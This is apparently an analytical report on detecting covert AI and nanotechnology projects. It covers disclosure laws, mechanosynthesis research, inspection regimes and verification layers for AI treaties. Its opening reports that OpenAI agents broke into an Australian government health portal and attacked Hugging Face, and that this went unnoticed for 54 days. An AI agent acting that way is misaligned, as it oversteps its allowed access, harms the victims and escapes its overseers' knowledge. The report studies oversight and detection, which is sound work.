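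ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed the 30 days to "validating and investigating the facts". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), the company said it had wanted to give the agencies a full report but should have shared its early findings sooner.

The delay doesn't establish that OpenAI meant to hide the breach. Its staff discovered the breach by reviewing old test and training runs after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and the company then reported it. Leaders who were determined to keep it secret could have chosen not to send the email. But a company that wanted to put off bad news might also have taken 30 days to check its facts. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the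 email and says Altman didn't mention the breach. Altman may not have known about it by then.

The 54 days are more worrying for anyone relying on companies to report what their models can do. Even honest leaders couldn't have told the government what their agent had done during that time, because they didn't know. Information Age reports that the review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so the evidence was in OpenAI's records long before anyone there read it. The Australian agencies missed the break-in too, although it happened on their own server. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to find out why.

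This breach was easier to recognise than a new capability would be, because it had a date, a victim and a list of files. If a model gets better at research gradually, its developers may disagree for months about whether there is anything to report.

### What companies have to disclose

Some laws now require companies to report on internal models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have nearly identical provisions on internal use. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Most of the comparison below follows Kwon and Casper, who examined the laws as they stood in January 2026. The last row describes the agreement that President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026.

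| Rule | What companies must do about internal models | Reports of serious incidents | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Send the state confidential risk summaries every quarter | Within 15 days | No independent check of the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, and register as a developer | Within 72 hours | Registration identifies companies but not their models |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Describe their safety procedures in general terms | Required even for unreleased models | Detailed reports are due when a model goes on the market |
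| White House accord | Monitor models, hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee | Not among its four layers of control | Voluntary |

Both state laws apply to a model that a company uses "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word, so the leaders could claim that a powerful model was still an experiment. The company also decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose, so a long series of small improvements might never be disclosed. Even so, leaders who hid a dangerous model would probably have to file a misleading summary. An employee who exposed them would then be reporting a breach of the law, which makes legal protection more likely.

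The European rules are less clear. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and Kwon and Casper think that using a model this way would usually count as placing it on the market. If so, it should also trigger the detailed report, yet they conclude that regulators would receive only the general description for a purely internal system. These boundaries are untested, and the Act might not cover an American company that used its model only in the United States.

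Kwon and Casper point out a circular problem in a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The act would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model parameters. But the department would first have to know which developers to ask, and it would see no sign of a model used only inside a company. A company could break this law for years unless someone informed on it or it released the model.

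The state deadlines might have shortened part of the Medicare delay. Counting from OpenAI's discovery on 11 August, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 14 August and a 15-day limit on 26 August. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before the discovery. The reports would also have gone to American state officials, and it is doubtful that a breach that hurt nobody would have qualified.

The White House accord adds no legal duty. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. The auditors and the company's own safety team report to a committee of its board. That could stop a chief executive from hiding a model from the directors, but it would not stop the directors from helping to hide it from the government.

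Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company, could see more than a visiting auditor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to having them, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman had promised the same for OpenAI. How much this helps depends on which models the evaluators can see and whom they may tell. If they need the company's permission to speak, their presence only means that a few more people know about the work.

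In October an Australian parliamentary inquiry proposed that the government place independent experts in the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI told the inquiry it would support a duty to report incidents like the Medicare breach. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review. That review only asks officials to consider mandatory reporting, though some press reports described it as settled. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no new duty and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Until then, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje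 dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

Kokotajlo wants companies to tell the public as well as the government. Once their models passed certain benchmark scores, they would publish the best results of any model they had, released or not. They would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they were using internally, and publish their reasons for thinking those models safe. He accepts that dangerous people would learn about new capabilities sooner, but thinks companies exaggerate the danger because China's government would know anyway. That may be true of a government with good spies, but the argument is weaker for criminals, who would otherwise have to wait for the public release.

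## What would a secret nanotechnology project need?

A group that wanted to train a large AI model in secret would know roughly what to buy, but a group pursuing molecular manufacturing would not. The most advanced experiments so far have needed special microscopes and a few dozen scientists, which a rich private group could afford, but the largest carbon pattern these experiments have produced contains 18 atoms.

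### Two meanings of nanotechnology

Most nanotechnology on sale today consists of very small things that factories make in bulk. Sunscreen makers add mineral particles tens of nanometres across (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre), coating makers use similar particles to resist scratches, and chip factories print features of about that size, all without controlling where each atom goes.

Drexler proposed doing that in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992). Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology to study the consequences. In an early 2005 interview with Rawstern, editor of the newsletter NanoNews-Now, they distinguished molecular manufacturing by its aim of "direct programmable control of reactions between individual molecules".

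### How mechanosynthesis works

In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random, and the chemist controls the ingredients and conditions. In mechanosynthesis, a machine also controls where the molecules meet. The usual starting point is a scanning probe microscope, which moves a very fine tip across a surface and builds up a picture of the atoms. The tip can also change what it touches. A full cycle would go like this:

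1. The tip carries a reactive group, such as a pair of carbon atoms ready to form a bond.
2. The microscope moves the tip over a chosen spot, with an error smaller than an atom.
3. The tip approaches until the group bonds to the surface, then pulls back. If the bond between the group and the tip breaks first, the group stays behind.
4. The empty tip picks up a new group and starts again.

When adding material, the third step fails if the group is bonded more strongly to the tip than to the surface. The tip then keeps the group and may also pull an atom out of the surface, which is useful when removing material.

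### Why self-copying would change the cost

Phoenix (2005), in *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, set out three milestones. The first is programmed control over the assembly of molecules, the second is a machine that can build more such machines, and the third is a system that combines their output into large products. The second matters most for cost, as he showed with a microscope that weighs 2 kg and places ten carbon atoms a second. A carbon atom weighs about 2 × 10⁻²⁶ kg, so

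time to make its own weight = 2 kg ÷ (2 × 10⁻²⁶ kg × 10 per second) = 10²⁵ seconds

This is about 300 million billion years. (Phoenix's printed figure is some 20 times longer, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.)

Shrinking a tool to a tenth of its length cuts its weight to about a thousandth and lets it work about ten times as fast, so it can make its own weight 10,000 times sooner. Shrinking the microscope a millionfold, to 100 nanometres, would bring the time down to about ten seconds. Phoenix thought even 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours, would be good enough, which is about how long an inkjet printer takes to print its own weight in ink.

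Suppose one of these tiny tools could copy itself every 10,000 seconds, and each copy did the same. Going from one tool to a kilogram of them would take 59 doublings, or about a week. The first tool might take hundreds of millions of dollars and decades of work to build, while the rest would cost little more than their materials and energy. This estimate leaves out defects, waste heat and the difficulty of supplying and controlling so many tools, all of which would slow the process.

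Freitas (2006), in *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, imagined the result as a 10 kg household machine that costs about $4,400 and makes a kilogram of goods an hour. Running half the time for ten years, it would make nearly 44 tonnes, and the price of the machine would add ten cents to the cost of each kilogram. The machine doesn't exist and these figures are assumptions, but they explain why a group might spend a fortune to build the first one.

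Copying doesn't require the free-roaming replicators that Joy feared. Drexler and Phoenix argued in 2004 that simple robot arms fixed inside a desktop factory would be more practical, and such a factory couldn't make anything without purified raw materials. This reduces the risk of a runaway accident, but not of deliberate misuse.

### The dispute over feasibility

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering hollow carbon molecules, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that molecular assemblers could never work. He said a machine would have to control all the atoms around a reaction, and there wouldn't be room for that many "fingers" because they would be too fat. He also said the fingers would be sticky, because an atom that bonded to one might not come off.

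Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers that grasp single atoms. He said a tool would carry one reactive group, and the shape of the surrounding molecule would hold everything else in place. He pointed to enzymes and ribosomes, the structures that build proteins in living cells, as proof that molecular machines can guide reactions. In their final exchange, published in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can't make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. He asked what chemistry Drexler would use instead.

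The physicist Richard Jones also pointed out that heat keeps everything at this scale in constant motion and that surfaces stick together. He therefore thought engineers would do better to copy the soft machinery of cells than to build tiny rigid gears. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle are the main advocates of the most ambitious version of nanotechnology, which would build products out of diamond-like material. They replied in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008) that several of Jones's points were "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". That may be right, but calling the problems research challenges doesn't show that they can be solved.

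Supporters have also argued that the idea breaks no law of physics. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* compared it to the computer, since people knew the basic parts of a relay computer in the early 19th century but built one only much later. The comparison suggests the machines may be possible, but it does not help predict when someone might build them.

In a 2006 review, a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions molecular manufacturing systems could carry out, how fast, or with what error rates. It called for "proof-of-principle studies" to settle the matter. Christine Peterson welcomed that call on behalf of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular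 manufacturing*.

Researchers had already done some relevant experiments. IBM researchers spelled out their company's name with 35 xenon atoms in 1989, and a Japanese team removed and replaced single silicon atoms by mechanical force alone in 2003. In October 2008 Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, began experiments to test Freitas and Merkle's proposals, according to the Nanofactory Collaboration, a research network that Freitas and Merkle founded in 2001. Nobody has yet reported building a piece of diamond this way. The strongest results so far come from a Canadian company working with silicon.

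### CBN Nano Technologies

The company grew out of a start-up called Nanofactory. Damian Allis, a chemist, joined it in 2008, according to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a page on his website, Somewhereville. Wang describes it as extremely secretive in *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers* and says Jeremy Barton became its second employee in 2009. Wang was an early investor and drew some of this history from an AI-generated summary, so the details may not be reliable.

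The Canadian Bank Note Company, a family-owned printer of banknotes and passports, set up CBN Nano Technologies in 2017, hoping to make security features that nobody could forge. Henderson's *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification* (2019) reports that it bought a Californian company in 2018 and moved many of the employees to Ottawa. In July 2019 the government put C$40 million into the company's C$220 million project, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019).

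This was a lawful project that the state helped pay for. The public could read about its aims and budget in 2019, but learned little about what its scientists could do until they published a series of papers in 2025 and 2026.

The central idea is to invert the scanning tunneling microscope, because an ordinary tip ends in an uncertain arrangement of atoms, which makes it a poor chemical tool. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe with a flat silicon end, facing a surface scattered with small three-legged molecules. Each upright molecule acts as a tip that images the silicon and can then react with it. In 27 of 28 trials, a molecule removed a chosen hydrogen atom with the voltage set to zero, so that movement rather than electricity caused the reaction.

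In May 2026 the company reported adding material. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes coating the silicon with hydrogen, exposing two neighbouring silicon atoms and placing a pair of carbon atoms across them. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts (93%). The team made the 18-atom pattern by placing nine pairs in the shape of an X. They also added a second pair to one already in place, making a chain of four carbon atoms, the longest so far. Building two such chains side by side took four steps, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%, so the whole sequence should work about 70% of the time.

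A third paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, June 2026), shows how much the result depends on the surface. On bare silicon, the same kind of molecule left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and in many others it pulled out a silicon atom. This is very close to Smalley's sticky finger problem. The chemists' explanation was that the bonds on either side of the carbon pair are almost equally strong. They replaced one atom in the molecule's core to strengthen its grip and shortened its legs. The new version removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 63 at 4 kelvin (−269 °C) and 100 at 77 kelvin (−196 °C).

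These results refute the claim that tools can never place or release atoms reliably. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article from a cryonics publication, goes further and says they substantially support Drexler on the central point of the debate. Cryonicists hope that molecular machines will one day repair frozen bodies, so they have a reason to judge the results generously. Even so, the article lists reloadable tools, automation, parallel operation and independent replication among the things still missing. Each of the company's molecules works once, then the operator moves to a fresh one, so the fourth step of the cycle hasn't happened yet. All three papers are preprints, and Blue's team treats the underlying data as company property.

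The error rate is a major obstacle because errors compound. If each operation succeeds with probability *p*, then *n* in a row succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. At 93%, nine operations all succeed about half the time, and 100 do so about once in 1,400 tries. Phoenix's 100-nanometre tool would contain around 100 million atoms. He cited preliminary arguments that machines might achieve one error in 10⁹ to 10¹⁵ operations, whereas Cowie's team had about one in 15 for the simplest step. Operators can inspect each result and sometimes repair it, as Blue's team did when it removed a stray silicon atom. But checking every step in building a machine of that size would be far too slow unless software did it.

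### Zyvex Labs and the biological routes

Zyvex, an American company founded in 1997, was an earlier attempt to make a business out of molecular manufacturing. The Foresight Institute (2004) reported that Zyvex scientists contributed to a proposed method for building diamond structures and filed for a provisional patent. Its successor, Zyvex Labs, turned to more immediate uses. In 2022 it introduced a machine that removes hydrogen from silicon in patterns less than a nanometre wide, mainly for research on quantum computers. The machine patterns a surface very precisely but doesn't build upward from it.

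Other researchers start from biology. Phoenix described a 2004 DNA device that its designers could program to join different DNA strands. He thought it was a fairly small step from such devices to ones that copy themselves, yet no one has published a general-purpose version in the 21 years since. The building blocks have improved a great deal. Since 2006, researchers have folded long DNA strands into chosen shapes, a technique called DNA origami, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins. Brevix's *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026), a machine-written digest and therefore a weak source, mentions new design rules for folding DNA origami faster and with fewer failures.

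Experts disagree about which route is better. Open Philanthropy found that Drexler and Jones, who disagree on much else, both favoured the soft biological route, while Moriarty was more enthusiastic about probe microscopes. Drexler envisions using soft machines to build the more advanced ones, so a group that started with soft machines could still aim for a factory made of diamond-like material, the long-term goal of the Nanofactory Collaboration.

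### Equipment, people and published estimates

A group following the microscope route would need scanning probe microscopes, a very good vacuum, extreme cooling, chemists who can make new molecules, and people who can simulate reactions. Universities in many countries have all of these. A suitable microscope costs about a million dollars, far less than a thousand AI chips. The people are harder to find. Barrera's paper has 60 authors, and Cowie's team also thanks colleagues who designed and maintained custom hardware.

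This is enough for the first of four problems that the Nanofactory Collaboration considers unsolved, which is making the right bonds reliably. The other three are programming long sequences, running huge numbers of tools at once, and designing machine parts that work at this scale. Nobody can yet give a sensible list of the equipment those three would need.

Simulation has advanced the furthest. In 2008 Freitas and Merkle published a set of nine tools that, according to their calculations, could build diamond, make more of the same tools and recharge used ones. The project took three years and about 100,000 hours of computer time. The work was cheap and would have been easy to hide, but it produced only predictions, much as the Livermore physicists produced only a design.

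| Estimate or plan | What it covers | Time | People or money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix and Treder, interviewed by Rawstern, 2005 | Machines that build more machines | 10 to 15 years, perhaps under 10 | An effort comparable to the Manhattan Project |
| Phoenix, 2005 | The same | No estimate | No estimate, but compares IBM's $5 billion System/360 computer project |
| Freitas and Merkle's toolset, 2008 | Calculations for nine tools | 3 years | Two researchers |
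| Canadian Bank Note Company's plan in Henderson, 2019 | Research towards a commercial product | 5 years | C$220 million and 212 new researchers and technicians |

The 10-to-15-year forecast ran out in 2020. Phoenix and Treder may have expected more funding than the field received, but they were also confident that no scientific breakthrough was necessary. The Canadian plan is better evidence of cost because somebody paid for it. Its five years ended in 2024 with no product on the market. *A Nanofactory Roadmap*, a proposal for a full development programme, gives another idea of the pace. Freitas and Merkle list it in *Nanofactory Roadmap* with the dates 2008 and 2025.

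C$220 million was about US$170 million in 2019, roughly a sixth of Aum Shinrikyo's assets, so a rich private group could afford to get as far as the Canadians have. Time is the greater difficulty. If a covert group also needed 15 years or more, a 20% yearly risk of discovery would leave it at most a 3.5% chance of staying hidden. With a 5% yearly risk, the chance would be at most 46%. Even if it stayed hidden, the group would still be a very long way from a machine that copies itself.

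### Could better AI shrink the team or the time?

AI could do much of the desk work, such as proposing new tool molecules, running and interpreting simulations, and planning sequences of operations. It could also help at the microscope, where scientists now judge from changes in the image whether a reaction has succeeded. Blue and colleagues mention machine learning as one way to sort these images. Cowie's team moves the tool closer in steps of 50 picometres (trillionths of a metre), taking a new image after each step until something happens, and software is good at this kind of repetitive job.

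Laboratory work sets a limit on how much time this saves. If AI speeds up a fraction *f* of a project by a factor of *s*, then

new time = old time × (1 − *f* + *f* ÷ *s*)

Suppose half of a 15-year project is desk work and AI makes that half 100 times faster. The project still takes about seven and a half years, because chemists must make the molecules, engineers must repair the vacuum equipment, and experiments fail for reasons that no simulation included. The project would take less time if AI also chose better experiments, so that the group needed fewer, or if robots ran the laboratory day and night.

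Very capable AI might reduce the size of the team more than the length of the project. The group might not need its own specialists in simulation, software and image analysis, but it would still need people who are good with the equipment. The biological route would probably benefit most, because AI already designs proteins well and commercial suppliers make DNA to order. A group taking that route could test many designs without first building an unusual microscope.

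## What would give a secret nanotechnology project away?

A secret laboratory working on molecular manufacturing would buy equipment, hire people and order supplies, but thousands of lawful laboratories do the same for other reasons. The work would be easier to recognise if it succeeded, because machines that copy themselves give off heat.

### Signs from the laboratory

The microscope is probably the best thing to watch. Thousands of laboratories own a scanning probe microscope, but the most advanced experiments need one that works in a very good vacuum at a very low temperature. Nobody publishes exact counts of the laboratories that would look like a covert one, but probably a few hundred groups have such a microscope. Only a handful of companies make them, so a government could ask those companies for their customer lists. Most of the names would be universities, national laboratories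 and firms working on computer chips. The lists would also be incomplete, because physicists have been building their own microscopes since the first one in 1981.

The supplies reveal even less. Some of these microscopes need liquid helium, but hospitals buy it too, for tens of thousands of MRI scanners. Silicon wafers and laboratory chemicals are standard goods, and the experiments use tiny amounts of them.

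A group taking the biological route would order synthetic DNA, as tens of thousands of biology laboratories do. Many suppliers compare orders with the genes of dangerous viruses and bacteria to guard against biological weapons, but the short strands that fold DNA into a chosen shape needn't resemble any of those genes.

Hiring might attract more attention. One of CBN Nano Technologies' papers has 60 authors, and a team that size would include a noticeable share of the people who can do this work. A single vacancy would reveal little, because universities, chip makers and quantum computing companies all want the same physicists and chemists.

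If those people stopped publishing, their colleagues might notice, as Flyorov did when nuclear physicists went quiet. His method should work better here than in AI because the field is much smaller. But the Canadian company, a banknote printer, had an obvious innocent reason for its long silence about its results. Missing patents are just as hard to interpret, since many companies prefer to keep their inventions as trade secrets.

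The amount of money in the field also makes a small project hard to pick out. Clunan, Rodine-Hardy and colleagues (2014), in *Nanotechnology in a Globalized World*, report that more than 60 countries started national nanotechnology programmes between 2001 and 2014. They cite an estimate of $17.8 billion for global public and private spending in 2010. The Canadian plan, at about US$34 million a year, would have been about 0.2% of that. They also found that experts disagree on what counts as nanotechnology and that the statistics are of doubtful quality.

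Combining the signs would narrow the search. If 500 groups own a suitable microscope and 5% of them neither publish nor sell anything, investigators would have a manageable 25 sites to visit. But they would find a vacuum chamber and some silicon, and might be unable to tell a group that wants self-copying machines from one making parts for a quantum computer.

A microscope laboratory fits in a basement and probably uses a few tens of kilowatts, so it is much harder to find than a large AI data centre. Its purchases are also harder to interpret. The number of chips an AI group buys gives some idea of what it can train, but there is no similar guide to the later stages of molecular manufacturing, so nobody knows which purchases should cause alarm.

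### Difficulty as protection

For now, the difficulty of the work probably protects the world better than any search for hidden laboratories. Gubrud wrote in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) that it would be foolish to expect a small team to develop molecular manufacturing in the near term. He thought a serious effort would cost billions of dollars. Nearly 30 years later, open, government-funded projects are still placing carbon atoms two at a time. A covert group would have to do much better with less help, and it might have to stay hidden for decades.

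This protection may not last. Gubrud expected the cost to be much lower for a country that started a few years later. The same should be true of a private group, which could use whatever chemists, microscope makers and AI developers had achieved in the meantime. The risk from small groups would then grow as the field advanced, even if no secret laboratory had made progress of its own.

### What would inspectors look at?

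Gubrud was mainly worried about an arms race between states, so he wanted to monitor factories. He accepted that critics would easily dismiss a ban on making weapons with molecular machines as unverifiable. But he thought inspectors could verify a promise not to mass-produce such weapons or prepare factories to do so. Each country would let its treaty partners place monitoring equipment on its territory.

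Gubrud imagined machines that could copy themselves in as little as 15 minutes. At that rate, one kilogram would become a million tonnes after 30 doublings, or seven and a half hours, so monitoring would have to be continuous. He expected the first machines to be slower and to need special facilities, such as vats of fluid, which would give inspectors something to look for. He also warned that countries might abandon the arrangement in a crisis. A country caught building up in secret might attack before it lost its lead, much as Aum Shinrikyo attacked the subway when it learned that the police were about to search it.

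Howard (2002), who edited the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, proposed a much broader "Inner Space Treaty" in *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction* and sketched two versions of it. One would ban atomic engineering. The other, adapted from the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, would allow peaceful work but open all nanotechnology facilities and equipment to representatives of other member states. Governments would have to authorise and continuously supervise private projects, and would publish the locations and findings of the work as far as possible. A covert laboratory would be illegal if it operated without permission, so investigators wouldn't have to prove that it was building a weapon.

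The Outer Space Treaty is an awkward model for inspecting nanotechnology, because Moon bases would be very few and hard to hide. Howard acknowledged that nanotechnology involves vastly more facilities. If his draft treaty covered 10,000 of them and a team of four needed a week at each, visiting them all once a year would take nearly 900 inspectors, about three times as many as the International Atomic Energy Agency has. The draft also requires reasonable notice before a visit, so it has the same weakness as scheduled audits of AI chips.

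Commercial secrecy is another problem, which Howard raised without offering a solution. A foreign inspector who learned how a company's tool molecules worked might pass the design to a competitor. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement for biological weapons, citing the protection of business secrets as one reason. A compromise is possible, since the Chemical Weapons Convention lets companies cover sensitive equipment during inspections. The convention also provides for challenge inspections, but no member requested one in its first 25 years.

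Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the University of Dortmund, would avoid some of these problems by focusing on finished products. His *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (2005) recommended limits in seven areas, and he argued for them at greater length in a 2006 book. He would ban scattered sensors smaller than several centimetres, metal-free firearms, space weapons and, with very few exceptions, moving machines smaller than 20 to 50 centimetres. Inspectors can check a size limit by measuring an object, without deciding whether its purpose is military or civilian. Altmann expected many inventions to have both uses, with toy makers as well as armed forces developing small robots.

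Altmann thought terrorist groups were unlikely to develop such weapons themselves and would more probably obtain them from countries that had developed them. If he is right, limits on state programmes and exports would do more to keep the weapons from small groups than searching for the groups' laboratories, but would do little to stop a group that could develop the technology on its own. He thought preventing misuse in the long term would take "very intense inspection rights" and international criminal law.

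Clunan and colleagues doubt that nanotechnology will produce a new kind of weapon of mass destruction, which weakens the case for a treaty as broad as Howard's. In 2014 they found almost no national or international rules written specifically for nanotechnology's military and dual uses. Responsibility was passing to companies and individual scientists instead.

*Secret military nanotechnology development* (Nanowerk, 2007) presents a fictional scenario by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which stressed that the story was not a prediction. In the story, an American president orders a covert programme in 2014, and it has a working factory by 2017. China starts two years before the Americans but succeeds only in 2020, because keeping its research so well hidden slows the work. The CIA finds no sign of the Chinese programme.

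Both secrets come out when the governments use what they have built. China disarms North Korea with thousands of tiny aircraft. In Texas, hobbyists investigate radio tags on cereal boxes that are behaving oddly and find American surveillance devices inside them. By then, Congress has passed a law to control 3D printers and biology laboratories, which delays American bioscience for months and does nothing to expose the Chinese programme. The story isn't evidence, and its dates were far too early, but it reasonably suggests that such rules can burden the laboratories that obey them without exposing secret projects.

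### Heat from self-copying machines

Drexler warned in 1986 that self-copying machines might escape and consume the living world, a scenario that became known as "gray goo". In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), Freitas asked how fast this could happen and whether anyone would notice in time.

He estimated that the smallest machine able to live on plants and animals would contain about 70 million atoms and need at least 100 seconds to copy itself. With no other limits, the descendants of one machine could consume all living matter in about two hours. The main limit he found was waste heat. Using an estimate by Drexler, he assumed that the machines would release about 100 megajoules (MJ) for every kilogram they built. A population's heat output is then

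heat output = mass of machines × heat per kilogram built ÷ copying time

One tonne of machines copying themselves every 100 seconds would release a gigawatt, as much as a large power station produces. If each copy took a day instead, they would release about 1.2 MW, less than the AI site with 1,000 chips. Fast machines would therefore be much easier to detect, while slow ones would leave more time for a response.

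Freitas applied this to the whole planet. The Earth gets rid of extra heat by warming up and radiating more into space, so the machines can't work faster than a given temperature allows:

time for the last doubling = heat released ÷ (heat the Earth radiates − sunlight it absorbs)

| Average warming | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | At 10 MJ/kg | At 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 °C | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
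| 19 °C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 92 °C, when water boils | 12 days | 1 day | 17 minutes |

Freitas concluded that machines slow enough to add only about 4 °C of warming would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. He thought climate scientists would notice that warming immediately, which would give plenty of warning. Machines too slow to detect by their heat would take many years, and searchers could look for them in samples of soil, water and air. The slowest might never finish, because nature can replace an estimated 0.4% to 10% of all living matter each year.

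The 20 months may be an overestimate. Freitas multiplied 100 MJ/kg by all 5 × 10¹⁵ kg of living matter, which gives 5 × 10²³ joules. Elsewhere in the paper, he calculated that burning all of it would release only about 10²³ joules. Machines powered only by living matter couldn't give off more heat than that, and at 4 °C of warming it would escape into space in about four months.

Some of his other cases leave much less time. He considered machines that float in the air, build themselves from its gases and run on sunlight. After nearly two days, they might dim the sun by 1%, which instruments could detect. About three and a half hours later, they would block it completely. More sensitive dust monitors might give an earlier warning, but he said someone would first have to develop them.

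Freitas's argument also works poorly against a deliberate attack. An attacker might stop the machines from multiplying once there were enough to do the intended damage, long before they gave off enough heat to warm the planet. Freitas therefore proposed that tiny defensive machines patrol the living world. Checking every plant and animal cell about once a year would take around 10²¹ of them, so this method of detection requires already having the technology.

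Nobody has built a self-copying machine of this kind, so nobody has tested how fast one could work or whether it could digest wood, leaves and animals. The figure of 100 MJ per kilogram is also untested, and it matters most. Drexler thought 0.1 MJ might be possible in theory, which the table shows would cut 20 months to 14 hours. Freitas replied that no known design came close to that efficiency. He also assumed that somebody would be watching, and proposed that satellites continuously monitor the whole Earth for unexplained hot spots. Weather satellites already take infrared pictures every few minutes, but they also pick up wildfires, volcanoes and factories.

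Even an early warning would help only if someone could stop the machines. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) argues that effective defences should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. Joy feared that a planet-wide defence might attack the living world, the way a faulty immune system attacks the body.

A group with a desktop factory of the kind Drexler and Phoenix favoured wouldn't have to release self-copying machines. If the factory used 100 MJ per kilogram and made one kilogram an hour, it would give off about 28 kW of heat, roughly the same as the 16-chip AI site.

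## How likely is discovery when the methods are combined?

Power records miss small sites, chip registries miss smuggled chips, and employees may never talk. But a covert project has to evade all of these checks every year it runs, so the overall chance of discovery can be high even if each check is weak.

If each check has a fixed chance of finding the project in a year, and the checks work independently, then

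chance of escaping for a year = (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × (1 − *p*₃) × …

The earlier examples assumed a 20% yearly risk of discovery from all methods combined. If three independent methods each had a 20% chance of exposing a project in a given year, the project would have a 51% chance of staying secret for one year and 13% for three. Adding a fourth method would lower the one-year figure to 41% if its yearly chance were also 20%, but only to 49% if it were 5%.

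### Checks that fail together

Multiplying the chances of escaping each check gives the chance of escaping them all only if a project that escapes one is no more likely to escape the others. But a single advantage often helps a project escape several checks. A corrupt official can lose a complaint, block an inspection and warn the group about an informant. Aum Shinrikyo's legal status as a religion made the police cautious about acting on nearly every clue.

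Suppose half of all covert projects have protection like this that defeats all three checks for as long as the project lasts. Each check must then find 40% of the unprotected projects in the first year to still find 20% of all projects. The chance that a project escapes discovery for *T* years is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6^(3*T*). The table also shows the chances if only a quarter of projects have such protection.

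| Share of projects with a shared protection | Escape for 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 13% | 0.1% |
| A quarter | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Half | 61% | 51% | 50% |

The difference is small in the first year but very large after ten. Searching for more years doesn't help find the protected projects, and neither does adding a fourth check with the same weakness. A check without that weakness can help a lot, even if it is a poor one. If it found only 10% of projects a year, protected or not, it would cut the 50% in the bottom row to about 17%.

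### False alarms

Adding checks also increases the number of suspects. Suppose that 10,000 businesses own enough chips to interest investigators and that one of them is a covert project. In a year, each of three independent checks has a 20% chance of flagging the covert project and a 1% chance of flagging a given innocent business.

If investigators follow up every flag, they have a 49% chance of including the real project, but they will also investigate about 297 innocent businesses. If they wait until two checks agree, they will investigate only about three innocent businesses, but the chance of including the project falls to 10%. If they wait until all three agree, a business on their list has a 44% chance of being the real project, but they have less than a 1% chance of including the project in a given year.

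Investigators can do better by starting with an easy check that produces a long list of businesses, then using a more demanding one, such as a visit, to sort it. A national agency could visit 300 businesses a year, though it could hardly raid them all. The real list would probably include more innocent businesses than this example does, because some, such as Bitcoin mines, set off several checks at once.

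### Six layers of verification

Researchers studying AI treaties have tried to design checks that don't share weaknesses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "largely independent" layers of checks that could work even against a state determined to cheat. Inspectors would have to confirm that a country's declared AI work was what it claimed, and that it had no undeclared work, either inside a known data centre or at a secret site.

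| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Technical problems remain, and a supplier may be untrustworthy |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and check it against the owner's account | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use and similar signs, while secure computers check samples of the work | Inspectors need separate computers they can trust |
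| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

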